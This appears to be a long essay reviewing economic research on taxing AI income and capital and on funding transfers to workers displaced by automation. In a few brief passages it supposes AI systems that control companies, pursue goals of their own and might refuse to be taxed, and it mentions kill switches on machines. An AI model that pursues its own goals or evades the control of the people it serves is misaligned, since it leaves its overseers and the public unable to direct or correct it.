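A consumption tax acts like a tax on wages combined with a levy on existing wealth. The wage part discourages work, which limits how high consumption taxes can go today. If hardly anyone works, only the levy on existing wealth is left, and it causes almost no economic loss. In the model, if nobody does paid work, the tax can rise without limit. By raising it ever higher and sharing the revenue equally, the government could make everyone's consumption almost equal without reducing output.

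They also show that replacing a tax on the normal return with a consumption tax can make everyone better off, but the proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that nobody's earning ability ever changes. A worker who has just lost half her pay violates the second assumption, and probably the first.

In practice, consumption taxes also create waste because people evade them, shop abroad or do more for themselves at home. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of a tax that raises the price of dishwashers but leaves washing up by hand untaxed. This waste grows with the square of the tax rate, so it would matter much more at a rate of 100% than at 25%. If it keeps the consumption tax below the level the government wants, Korinek and Lockwood favor adding some tax on the normal return, because the first few percentage points of that tax do very little harm.

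The economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) thinks governments are better prepared for this than Korinek and Lockwood suggest. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, he points out that most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and that Americans can deduct many kinds of saving from their taxable income, which makes the income tax resemble a consumption tax. He also expects low rates to be enough if AI makes output abundant. This is consistent with the hold-harmless calculations, but low rates would not be enough for a government that wants displaced workers to keep their old share of a growing economy.

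Chen's tax also falls on what owners consume, so by Korinek and Lockwood's argument it could waste less than he assumes once few people work. But such a tax may collect very little. An owner with $10 billion who spends $20 million a year, tax included, would pay $4 million under a 25% consumption tax, or 0.04% of her wealth. The rest stays untaxed for as long as she reinvests it.

### Taxing rents

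A government can also tax rents without discouraging investment, if it can identify them. A cash-flow tax isolates them automatically by letting companies deduct investments immediately but not interest payments. The earlier start-up needs $100 million and has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $1.5 billion, and investors would not fund it if they were sure of losing half the shares. Under a 50% cash-flow tax, the government refunds half of their investment at the start and takes half of whatever the company becomes worth. Investors then put in $50 million and expect $75 million back. The government also puts in $50 million and gets back $75 million on average, for a net gain of $25 million, or half of the rent.

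This works only if the government pays the refund for failures too. In nine cases out of ten, it would lose $50 million on a failed company. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that treating gains and losses equally is hard in practice.

A windfall tax that applies only to successful investments is simpler, but it can easily take more than the rent. When the start-up succeeds, investors make fifteen times their money, but most of that gain only makes up for the nine similar companies that failed. If the government took half of everything above the original $100 million, investors would expect to get back only $80 million on average and would not invest.

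Some rents are easier to identify because nobody can produce more of the thing that earns them. Korinek and Lockwood list land, radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites and perhaps unique datasets. They also include rare earth deposits, but warn that companies would search less for new ones if the government took all the gains.

Profits from an AI monopoly are rents too, but they may at first be too small to compensate displaced workers. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which people build the AI. As AI improves, the wages of workers it can replace fall, while the wages of the engineers who build it rise faster than output. At first, a monopolist's profits grow more slowly than the displaced workers' losses, so the government has to tax both the profits and the engineers to cover those losses. Later, the profits grow large enough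 to cover the losses on their own.

If AI companies compete and so earn no monopoly profits, Jackson and Kanik would tax only the engineers. The tax rate needed to keep displaced workers at their old level of consumption first rises and then falls as AI improves. If the government instead wants all workers to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising. In the model, these taxes cause no efficiency loss, but only because people work the same amount whatever the tax, whereas real engineers could work less or move abroad.

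### Taxing the normal return while people still work

Many people who expect AI to do most work want to tax capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) argues that once software can do every task, computers and robots will be the scarce input and their owners will receive nearly all income. It concludes that only sharing out that capital, or taxing it to fund a basic income, would then reduce inequality for long. Trammell calls a global, progressive tax on capital essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. But Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave saving behavior out of their framework, so they can't estimate how much less capital people would build if the government taxed it.

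Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that taxes on capital income would hurt workers for as long as work still matters. He puts the normal return on capital at 3% to 5% a year after depreciation. If capital earns 4% and the government takes 40% of that, savers keep 2.4%. They stop replacing worn-out machines until scarcity raises the return to 6.7%, which is 4% after tax. Owners then earn the same rate as before on less capital, while workers earn less because they have fewer machines to work with.

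Albrecht adds that AI makes this worse. When machines easily replace people, the return on capital falls only slowly as machines are added, so the capital stock has to shrink much further before the return rises enough. The next table shows this effect for a 40% tax, using the same type of production function as Korinek and Lockwood, a required return of 4% and depreciation of 5% a year. The last column assumes that workers receive all the revenue.

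| Capital's share of income | Capital in the long run | Wages | Workers' income, including the revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | −32% | −12% | −2% |
| 60% | −48% | −32% | −9% |
| 90% | −93% | −90% | −70% |

So workers eventually lose from the tax even though they get all the revenue, and they lose more as capital's share of income rises. But those losses could be many decades away, and workers receive the revenue from the first year. Savers may also accept lower returns than Albrecht assumes. And if AI ends up doing all the work, there will be no wages for the tax to reduce, though it would still slow growth. Trammell's proposal is meant for that possible future, while Albrecht's objection applies to the transition before it.

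Economists have moved away from the view, based on theoretical results from the 1970s and 1980s, that the best tax on capital income is always zero. Bastani and Waldenström (2024) report in *AI, Automation and Taxation* that later research finds capital taxes can be useful for both fairness and efficiency. For example, Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning showed in 2020 that even when the best tax eventually falls to zero, it can stay high for centuries first.

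### The tax path that workers would choose

If workers controlled tax policy during a wave of automation, they might cut taxes on capital. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2024) reach this result in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*. In their model, entrepreneurs own all the capital and workers own nothing. Workers are the majority, so the government sets taxes and transfers purely in their interest. In the long run, it taxes capital income at 45% and wages at 9%, and pays workers transfers worth about 15% of output.

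Then machines become able to do 62% of tasks instead of 50%. Over the following decades, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 50%, while output rises by about 90% and wages by 69%. The best policy for workers is to cut the capital tax by around ten percentage points at first and let it climb back to 45%. The new technology has made extra machines more valuable than usual, so the lower tax speeds up investment, which raises wages and later transfers.

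Compared with keeping the tax at 45% throughout, this path improves workers' welfare by the equivalent of only 0.7% more consumption. Entrepreneurs gain 21.6%, even though the government gives their welfare no weight. Workers gain so little because the lower early tax that speeds up growth also reduces their transfers in those years. Entrepreneurs benefit throughout, since they pay less tax at the start and own more capital later.

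In the model, a temporary tax cut makes both workers and entrepreneurs better off on average, so keeping the tax at 45% forgoes a lot of income. But nearly all of that income would have gone to entrepreneurs, so a government that cares only about workers can keep the tax high while leaving them only slightly worse off. People in the model also live forever, whereas a displaced 60-year-old would get smaller transfers and might not live to see much of the resulting growth.

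Atolia and colleagues also assume that entrepreneurs spend 4% of their wealth each year, whatever taxes they expect. If they knew that the low tax was temporary, entrepreneurs might invest less than the model predicts.

### When AI companies reinvest almost everything

Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to fail if AI companies reinvest most of what they earn. The companies might do so because their owners already have more than they can spend, or because AI systems control the companies and pursue goals of their own. The government would then have to tax capital directly, deciding each year how much to take and how much to leave invested so that it can grow.

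In one model, AI owns all the capital and people live on what the government takes from it. If people's risk aversion is 1, the best yearly levy equals the rate at which they discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. The levy applies to the whole capital stock, including that year's growth, so if $100 of capital grows to $120, the government takes $4.80, almost a quarter of the growth.

A small levy repeated every year adds up. If capital grows by 20% a year, $100 becomes about $23,700 after 30 years. With a 4% levy it becomes about $7,000, which is 71% less. The share lost is the same at any growth rate, because

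capital with the levy ÷ capital without it = (1 − levy)^years

Most of this shrinkage is a transfer from owners to recipients, not waste. The government could instead take $71 out of every $100 in a single levy, invest it at the same 20%, and give people the same yearly payments for 30 years. The owners would keep $29, which would grow to the same $7,000. After a single levy, owners keep the full return on what they have left, so they have no new reason to save less. But a yearly levy lowers the return on every dollar they save. If they respond by spending more, so that their capital grows by 13% a year instead of 15%, they will have a further 44% less after 30 years. This response cannot occur in Korinek and Lockwood's model, where the AI reinvests the same share whatever the tax.

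Like the share levy in Sanders's bill, the single levy works this well only if investors don't expect it. Suppose investors want 10% a year and are sure that the government will take a fifth of their capital after five years. Their investment has to double in that time instead of growing by 61%. That requires a return of 15% a year, which some projects will not earn. A levy that applies only after an AI breakthrough deters AI investors just as much, even if they consider a breakthrough unlikely, because they are betting on the breakthrough that triggers it. Korinek and Lockwood leave such levies out of their recommended policies, partly because governments would struggle to make a credible promise not to repeat them.

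How much people should take each year also depends on how much they would value being richer later. In the general version of the formula, β is the value people place on next year's welfare relative to this year's, γ is risk aversion, and G is how much capital multiplies each year without the levy:

best levy = 1 − β^(1/γ) × G^(1/γ − 1)

With β at 0.96, the formula gives these rates:

| Risk aversion | Capital would grow 20% a year | Capital would grow 50% a year |
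|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 11% | 20% |
| 4 | 14% | 27% |

When risk aversion is above 1, faster growth raises the best levy. Growth here continues year after year, so people in the future will be much richer than people today and will value an extra dollar less. In Chen's model, output jumped only once, and this did not raise the best tax. At 20% growth, the 11% levy gives people more than two and a half times as much in the first year as the 4% levy. After about 14 years the 4% levy pays more, because it has left more capital to grow.

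Weinzierl reaches a similar view without a formula. He writes that when there is plenty of everything, discouraging some investment is a minor concern. He also thinks taxes on capital help people accept the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that standard models leave out. He doesn't measure this benefit and supports it only by observing that most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits despite economists' advice.

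He is more skeptical about taxing AI that people don't control, and asks why such an AI would let anyone tax it. He also doubts that a basic income would be enough for people who have lost their jobs, and would consider paying them to do meaningful work that the market doesn't reward. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research that finds such payments worthwhile only if work has benefits people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as friendships or structure in their day.

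### Taxing tokens and computing power

Many current proposals tax the visible parts of the AI industry. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centers, chips, and AI companies' revenue and windfall profits, among others. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an American proposal to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. If AI causes mass unemployment, the revenue would pay for jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

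Korinek and Lockwood judge a tax on AI tokens by who buys the tokens. A tax on tokens that people buy for their own use is a consumption tax and does little harm. A tax on tokens that businesses buy distorts how they produce things. Suppose an accounting firm can prepare a tax return with $50 of AI services or $54 of a person's time. A 10% token tax raises the cost of using AI to $55, so the firm hires the person instead. The government collects nothing, and the return costs society $4 more. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt business purchases, as value-added taxes do.

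Exempting business use would remove much of the revenue, since businesses buy a lot of AI services. Some economists also want to tax business use to slow automation. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds, in a separate model, that the government should start taxing AI once it is good enough to make office workers consider switching to manual jobs.

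The number of tokens is also a poor measure of value. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million and 200% to the price of one that costs 50 cents. As *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* points out, providers can change what counts as a token. A company that made its tokens twice as long would halve its tax bill. A tax set as a percentage of the sale price avoids both problems.

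A tax on AI use is at least hard for AI companies to escape by moving abroad. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI is harder to tax than physical machines because it is intangible and mobile. *Token Taxes* argues that a tax at the point of sale raises money where people use AI, wherever the servers are. This helps countries with no AI companies of their own, which could not tax foreign AI companies' profits or capital.

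Taxes on chips and data centers are taxes on capital, so in an economy with human workers they have the problem Albrecht describes. Korinek and Lockwood would save them for the later stage, when AI companies reinvest almost everything.

### What taxes on income and capital have cost so far

These models depend on how strongly people respond to taxes. The best measurements of that response come from economies where most people work, so some of them would be a poor guide to an economy where few people do.

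The most common measure is the elasticity of taxable income, which is how much more income people report when they keep more of each extra dollar. In *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates* (2012), Emmanuel Saez, Joel Slemrod and Seth Giertz conclude that the best estimates lie between 0.12 and 0.40. With a middle value of 0.25 and a top tax rate of 42.5%, they calculate that a further increase raises about 72 cents for each dollar it costs high earners, so about 28% is lost.

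This gives a rough check on Chen's waste formula, which puts the loss on the last dollar at 2δτ, where τ is the tax rate. A 28% loss at a 42.5% tax implies a δ of about 0.33, and the low and high estimates of the elasticity imply 0.16 and 0.52. Chen's usual δ of 0.5 is near the top of that range, and his "grossly inefficient" 0.9 is well above it.

The check is less reliable for AI owners. High earners respond to taxes partly by working less, which would matter little if AI did the work. But they also change how and when they report income. A founder can do this more easily than an employee, because she can leave her gains in the company's shares and pay no tax on them until she sells.

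*A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (Hendren and Sprung-Keyser, 2020) compares 133 American policies. It divides what each policy was worth to the people it helped by its net cost to the government, including later changes in tax revenue. Most policies for adults gave between 50 cents and $2 of benefit per dollar of net cost. Spending on the health and education of poor children gave more than $5 on average, and often paid for itself.

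Their method also applies to taxes. By their estimates, each dollar the government raised cost high earners $1.85 under the 1993 top tax increase and $1.16 under the 2013 one, with wide margins of error. If the money went to a program worth 90 cents per dollar to its recipients, they would gain 49 to 78 cents for each dollar the high earners lost. At a risk aversion of 1, this transfer passes Okun's test if the recipients have less than half as much as the high earners.

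The ranking of these policies might change if paid work disappeared. Spending on children ranked so high largely because the children later earned more and paid more tax. If AI did most jobs, education could still be valuable, but it would no longer pay for itself through those taxes. Cash for adults would lose less of its value, because its main benefit is the money itself.

Evidence on how companies respond to taxes applies better to AI income, because companies would still decide how much to invest. *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Eric Zwick and James Mahon, 2017) studied more than 120,000 American firms after the government let them deduct the cost of some investments sooner. Investment in qualifying equipment rose by about 10% relative to investment in non-qualifying equipment between 2001 and 2004, and by 17% between 2008 and 2010. Small firms responded almost twice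 as strongly as large ones.

*Capital Tax Reform and the Real Economy* (Yagan 2015) found no such response to a large cut in the dividend tax in 2003. The top rate fell from 38.6% to 15% for only one legal type of corporation, and investment by these corporations did not diverge from investment by similar ones whose owners paid no dividend tax. Both findings can be true if companies pay for new investment mostly out of their own profits. A dividend tax then falls mainly on wealth already in the company, while the deduction changes what a new machine costs. A tax on AI companies would probably do less harm if it resembled the dividend tax. However, AI start-ups and labs raise huge sums from outside investors, who would take a future dividend tax into account.

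A yearly levy on capital resembles a wealth tax, and people can respond strongly to wealth taxes. In *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, Marius Brülhart and colleagues (2022) studied Switzerland, where rates differ between cantons. They found that cutting the tax by one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43% after six years, while the tax saved would by itself have added only about 6%. They attribute about a quarter of the response to people moving and a fifth to rising house prices, and suspect that much of the rest was wealth people had previously hidden. Swiss banks did not report their customers' wealth to the tax authorities, so better reporting would probably reduce the response. For a 4% levy on AI capital, the revenue lost to hiding and relocation might be a bigger problem than slower growth. Hidden wealth still exists, so the loss to society is smaller than the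 loss of revenue.

Transfers can also lead the people who receive them to work less. In the largest recent American trial, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) reports that the first group worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the second and was two percentage points less likely to have a job. Households in the first group earned at least 21 cents less for each dollar of the payments.

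People valued the free time they gained, so only part of those 21 cents is waste. The cost to everyone else is the tax on the lost earnings, about 5 cents per dollar at a 25% rate.

Payments that last longer might reduce work more. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues compared Americans who had won lotteries with people who won later, and found that an extra dollar of unearned income reduced winners' earnings by about 50 cents and the taxes they paid on work by 10 cents. By contrast, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in 2022 that Alaska's permanent yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 per person, had not reduced employment, though it had increased part-time work. One possible reason is that the dividend is too small to live on. Another is that everyone in Alaska receives it, so the extra spending creates jobs.

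All these people could have kept working. If our worker has lost half her pay but still has a job, a payment of $30,000 a year might lead her to work less, which the lottery study suggests could cost the government about $3,000 a year in taxes. If AI has left her with no job to give up, the payment causes no such loss.

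## Whether the transfer would be paid, and who would be left out

Every calculation so far assumes that a government collects the tax and passes the money on. But a government that promises transfers before a singularity might drop them afterwards, and one that wants to pay might find that most AI income belongs to people in other countries.

### Promises that become costly to keep

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government can have good reason to make a promise and later to break it. Economists call this the time-consistency problem, and it can hurt both AI owners and displaced workers.

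Suppose a government promises low taxes so that investors will build data centers, and the tax brings in $200 billion a year. Once the data centers exist, the government could seize shares worth $2 trillion, though nobody would invest there again. At 5% interest, $200 billion a year forever is worth $4 trillion, so a patient government keeps its promise. A government that looks only four years ahead values the same revenue at about $710 billion, so it seizes the shares. Investors can foresee this and will build less, even if the government is sincere.

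Workers face the opposite danger. If they let AI go ahead in return for a promised transfer, as in Chen's veto argument, they may later be unable to ban it, and a strike may cost employers nothing. Owners with enough influence to end the transfer then have to decide whether that is worth the risk. If they care only about their expected income, they will tolerate a tax as long as

tax rate ≤ chance that ending the transfer causes a backlash × share of income they would lose in it

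If owners face a 10% chance of a backlash that would cost them half their income, they will accept a tax of up to 5% to avoid it. They would therefore end the transfer in Chen's baseline, where the hold-harmless rate is 20%, but keep paying in his large singularity, where it is under 4%. Growth helps here by lowering the tax needed. But if better surveillance halved the chance of a backlash, owners would no longer accept even a 4% tax.

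### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to weaken ordinary people's bargaining power. They argue that governments and companies look after people for two reasons: people produce taxes and profits, and they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. AI that replaces labor removes the first reason, because a state that lives on taxes from AI companies gains no revenue by educating workers or supporting them between jobs. AI also weakens the second, because surveillance and autonomous drones could help rulers defeat an uprising.

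The argument also applies to well-meaning governments. A government that taxes its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind rival states that spend the money on more AI. Every government might then cut its transfers, even if all of them would prefer to pay.

Drago and Laine base much of their case on countries that live off natural resources. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that rulers like Oman's are generous because they face credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who pays out of fear can stop paying when the fear passes.

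Norway is a more hopeful case. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and its people are among the richest in the world. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for rich democracies that have AI companies. But Norwegians still run their own economy and staff their own army, so Norway can't show how a democracy would treat citizens whose work it no longer needs.

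Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, reply that this view may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country already makes large transfers to people whose labor is not highly valued, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Wealthy taxpayers pay partly because other people's taxes fund a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats. Trammell and Ho see no reason this arrangement must end when few people work. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, similarly argues that most Americans have no job at any given time, often because they are children, retired or caring for someone, and that the welfare state already has ways to support them.

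Some of these examples are weak parallels, because workers who pay for pensions expect to draw their own later, and most children have parents who work. An AI owner will probably never be a displaced translator, so she has no such reason to pay. People with lifelong disabilities are a closer parallel, since most of the taxpayers who support them will never need the same help. But people with such disabilities are a small part of the population, and supporting half the workforce would cost far more.

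The evidence does not settle whether owners would keep paying for the transfer, but it favors setting the terms early. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the people affected usually have to force the powerful to agree to a social contract. If so, workers should seek a transfer while employers still need their labor.

### Cash, state funds and personal capital

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control people would have over the capital that supports them. The first two columns of the table follow their ranking, from least control to most. The last column lists ways the payments could still end.

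| Proposal | What people control | What could end the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | Owners change their minds |
| Universal basic income | Their votes, which influence laws and taxes | A new law, or companies moving abroad |
| State investment fund | Their votes, plus the state's power as a shareholder | A government that spends the fund on something else |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares and shareholder votes | Confiscation, or managers who never pay dividends |
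| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Devices that can shut down or destroy machines | A state that disables the devices |

The devices in the last row would let people switch off machines, as a substitute for withholding their labor in a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and that doing it badly would be immensely risky. They include it to show how far control could go.

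A state fund and personal shares both keep paying if a company moves abroad, whereas a basic income depends on what the government can still tax at home. The choice between a state fund and personal shares is less clear than the ranking suggests. Trammell and Ho note that a democratic fund voting as one large shareholder might influence a company more than millions of people with a few shares each.

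People could also use a basic income to buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital anyway: people might save too little, wide ownership protects everyone from a few very powerful owners, and a state can invest more cheaply than individuals. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, or ownership would become concentrated again. But that rule would also prevent our worker from selling her shares to pay for retraining.

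A legislature can also let a cash payment shrink relative to capital income without repealing it. If the payment grows by 2% a year and capital income by 10%, the payment's share of capital income falls to less than a quarter of its original level within 20 years. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for such slow growth. A payment that rises automatically with capital income would be harder to erode, because owners would have to get the rule changed openly.

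### When the income goes abroad

A country may be willing to pay and still have little to tax. Leaving out taxes and transfers, the income equation that Growiec and colleagues use becomes

residents' income = wages + (1 − z₁) × capital income + (1 − z₂) × AI income

Here z₁ and z₂ are the shares of capital income and AI income that residents do not receive. That income might go to foreign shareholders, or to AI systems that keep and reinvest their earnings. The equation is the same in both cases because residents can't spend the money.

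Suppose a country produces $100 billion a year, with $60 billion going to workers and $40 billion to local owners of ordinary capital. AI raises output to $120 billion. Wages fall to $40 billion, owners of ordinary capital still receive $40 billion, and the remaining $40 billion is income from AI. How residents fare depends on who gets that income.

| Share of AI income that residents do not receive | Residents' total income | Tax on residents' AI income needed to replace lost wages |
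|---|---|---|
| None | $120 billion | 50% |
| Half | $100 billion | 100% |
| 90% | $84 billion | Impossible, since residents' AI income is only $4 billion |

In the last row, output has risen by 20% but residents have lost 16% of their income, so no transfer within the country can protect everyone. The government could make up the lost wages by also taxing local shops and factories, but their owners would then be poorer than before AI. Chen's argument that abundance makes compensation easy may fail for this country even if it holds for the world as a whole.

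Growiec and colleagues point out that foreign ownership can also make inequality look lower, because the richest owners no longer count as residents. A government that judged its policies by inequality among its own citizens could therefore overlook the loss.

The two cases differ in what a country can do about them. It can buy shares in foreign AI companies before the gains arrive. The equation doesn't include this option because it omits income from investments abroad. At a 4% return, replacing $16 billion a year takes $400 billion of shares. If AI shares rise fivefold, the country needs to buy $80 billion of them, or 80% of a year's income, before the rise. Many poor countries could not raise that much, for the same reason that our worker can't insure herself with $20,000. If an AI system owns itself, there may also be no shares in it to buy.

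*Token Taxes* proposes that countries also tax AI where people use it. Whether that makes a country richer depends on who bears the tax. Suppose the government adds a 25% tax on AI sales in the case shown in the last row of the table. If the foreign supplier cuts its price so that customers still spend $40 billion, the government collects $8 billion, nearly all of it from abroad, and residents' income rises to about $91 billion. If the supplier keeps its price and customers buy as much as before, the government collects $10 billion, but local businesses pay all of it and national income stays at $84 billion. Only a supplier that sells well above cost can afford to absorb some of the tax.

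Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on AI software to raise less and less revenue as income shifts to the owners of computers and robots. This is less of a problem if the tax applies to the full price of an AI service, since that price includes the cost of the computers.

Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Mark Garman in which large companies hand over part of their stock to a public fund, and a variant that bases the contributions on domestic sales. Under the variant, a country with many customers but no AI companies could claim a stake, though it would need enough buying power to keep the companies from leaving its market.

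The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) suggests a global agreement to cap the production of computers and robots. Companies would buy tradable permits to build them, and states would pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues think this would be harder to evade than a tax on existing capital, because companies have to pay before they build. But a country without data centers would gain only if the agreement gave it part of the revenue.

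Taxes on land and electricity are also hard to escape, but they mainly help the countries with the data centers. Growiec and colleagues also cite an estimate that natural resources account for less than 5% of all income. They conclude that both basic income and universal basic capital would work better with international coordination, since owners would otherwise have reason to move their capital. The countries with most of the AI income have the least to gain from coordinating.

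### What should start the payments

Chen's answer to the commitment problem is a law that starts payments automatically, which would also avoid delay. Amodei (2026) warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "the full country of geniuses". According to Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, governments have no plan for large-scale displacement.

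A law that pays transfers automatically needs a measurable trigger. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties the scale of its proposals to unemployment. In its 10% scenario, the company would expand unemployment insurance and add relief for basic needs. If unemployment became unprecedented, it would consider a basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways of sharing equity. But the unemployment rate misses people whose pay falls, and a government that wanted to avoid paying could lower the rate by putting jobless people on training courses so that they no longer counted as unemployed.

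Labor's share of income reflects pay cuts, but it has other faults. American statisticians count many stock options as pay when employees exercise them, so a boom in AI shares could raise labor's share while most workers get poorer. The share also moves for reasons unrelated to AI. A law that started payments when the economy-wide share fell below 60% would have started them by 2019.

Any scheme based on lost pay also leaves out people who never got a job. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring juniors before they start firing anyone. A 22-year-old who can't find her first job has no previous salary to insure, even though AI may have deprived her of a career.

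A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of any exceptionally large future profits. Suppose AI companies promise 20% of their yearly profits above $500 billion. A company that earns $800 billion pays $60 billion. If it splits into two equal companies, each earns $400 billion and neither pays anything. A company can also lower its profits by reinvesting more. And if competition forces companies to pass the gains on to customers, no company reaches the threshold, however many workers AI displaces.

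A company might also cancel its promise. OpenAI's original structure limited what investors could earn and was meant to distribute any profits above that limit to the world. In 2025, Drago and Laine reported that the company was changing its structure to remove the limits. A promise in a company's own rules binds the company only to the extent that outsiders can enforce it. Stakes that the public already holds are safer, because a company can't take them back by amending its rules. It can still hold back dividends, though, or move its best business into a new firm.

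These designs differ most when growth and displacement do not arrive together.

| What sets the payment | Growth without displacement | Displacement without growth |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | No payment, and none needed | Payments start, but there is little AI income to tax |
| Labor's share of income | No payment, and none needed | Payments start, but there is little AI income to tax |
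| Company profits above a threshold | Large payments, though nobody has lost a job | Little or nothing |
| Stakes held in advance | The public gains anyway | The stakes may have lost value |

The right-hand column raises the question of who should bear the shortfall. Suppose 16 million American workers each lose $30,000 a year. Replacing all of that income costs $480 billion a year, which is 24% of AI owners' income if they earn $2 trillion but more than their entire income if they earn $400 billion. If the law instead fixes the tax at 30%, each worker gets $37,500 in the first case and $7,500 in the second. The government can fund this fixed-rate transfer in both cases, but the transfer insures workers poorly against displacement without growth.

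It would help if the government used two separate measures, AI profits to decide when to put money into a fund and falling pay to decide when to take it out. If growth came before displacement, the fund would build up a reserve before anyone needed it. If displacement came first, the fund would still be empty, and the government would have to borrow or use other taxes.

Even a clear formula guarantees a payment only as long as politicians accept it. Alaska's oil fund paid a yearly dividend set by a formula in state law until 2016, when the governor vetoed about half the money. The state's supreme court upheld the cut in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). The cut happened even though Alaska is a democracy, the dividend was popular, and all citizens received it.

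### Policies that work in more than one future

Nobody knows how much growth or displacement to expect, so policies that work in many scenarios would be especially valuable, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) conclude from a set of scenarios for the US economy. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies by durability across scenarios, feasibility, welfare and resilience, and whether the policy gives people agency and democratic power. Both work at Google DeepMind, and their essay appears on the DeepMind Institute website, which publishes its authors' own views, not Google's.

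A Google DeepMind paper also called *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses twenty-four policies in scenarios ranging from a mild shock to an economy without human labor. It recommends introducing support in phases, with a negative income tax at the center, and calls this the strategy of "least regret". Its assessments come from an automated multi-agent system, so they are weaker evidence than a trial of the policies would be.

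A negative income tax pays people whose income falls below a set level, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. If it pays half the gap between a person's income and $40,000, anyone with no income gets $20,000, including the 22-year-old who never found a job. Nobody has to prove that AI caused the loss, and no national statistic has to cross a threshold. If AI brings growth without displacement, few people claim. But our worker, whose pay has fallen from $60,000 to $30,000, gets only $5,000, a sixth of what she lost. And if displacement comes without growth, claims rise while the government has little extra income to tax.
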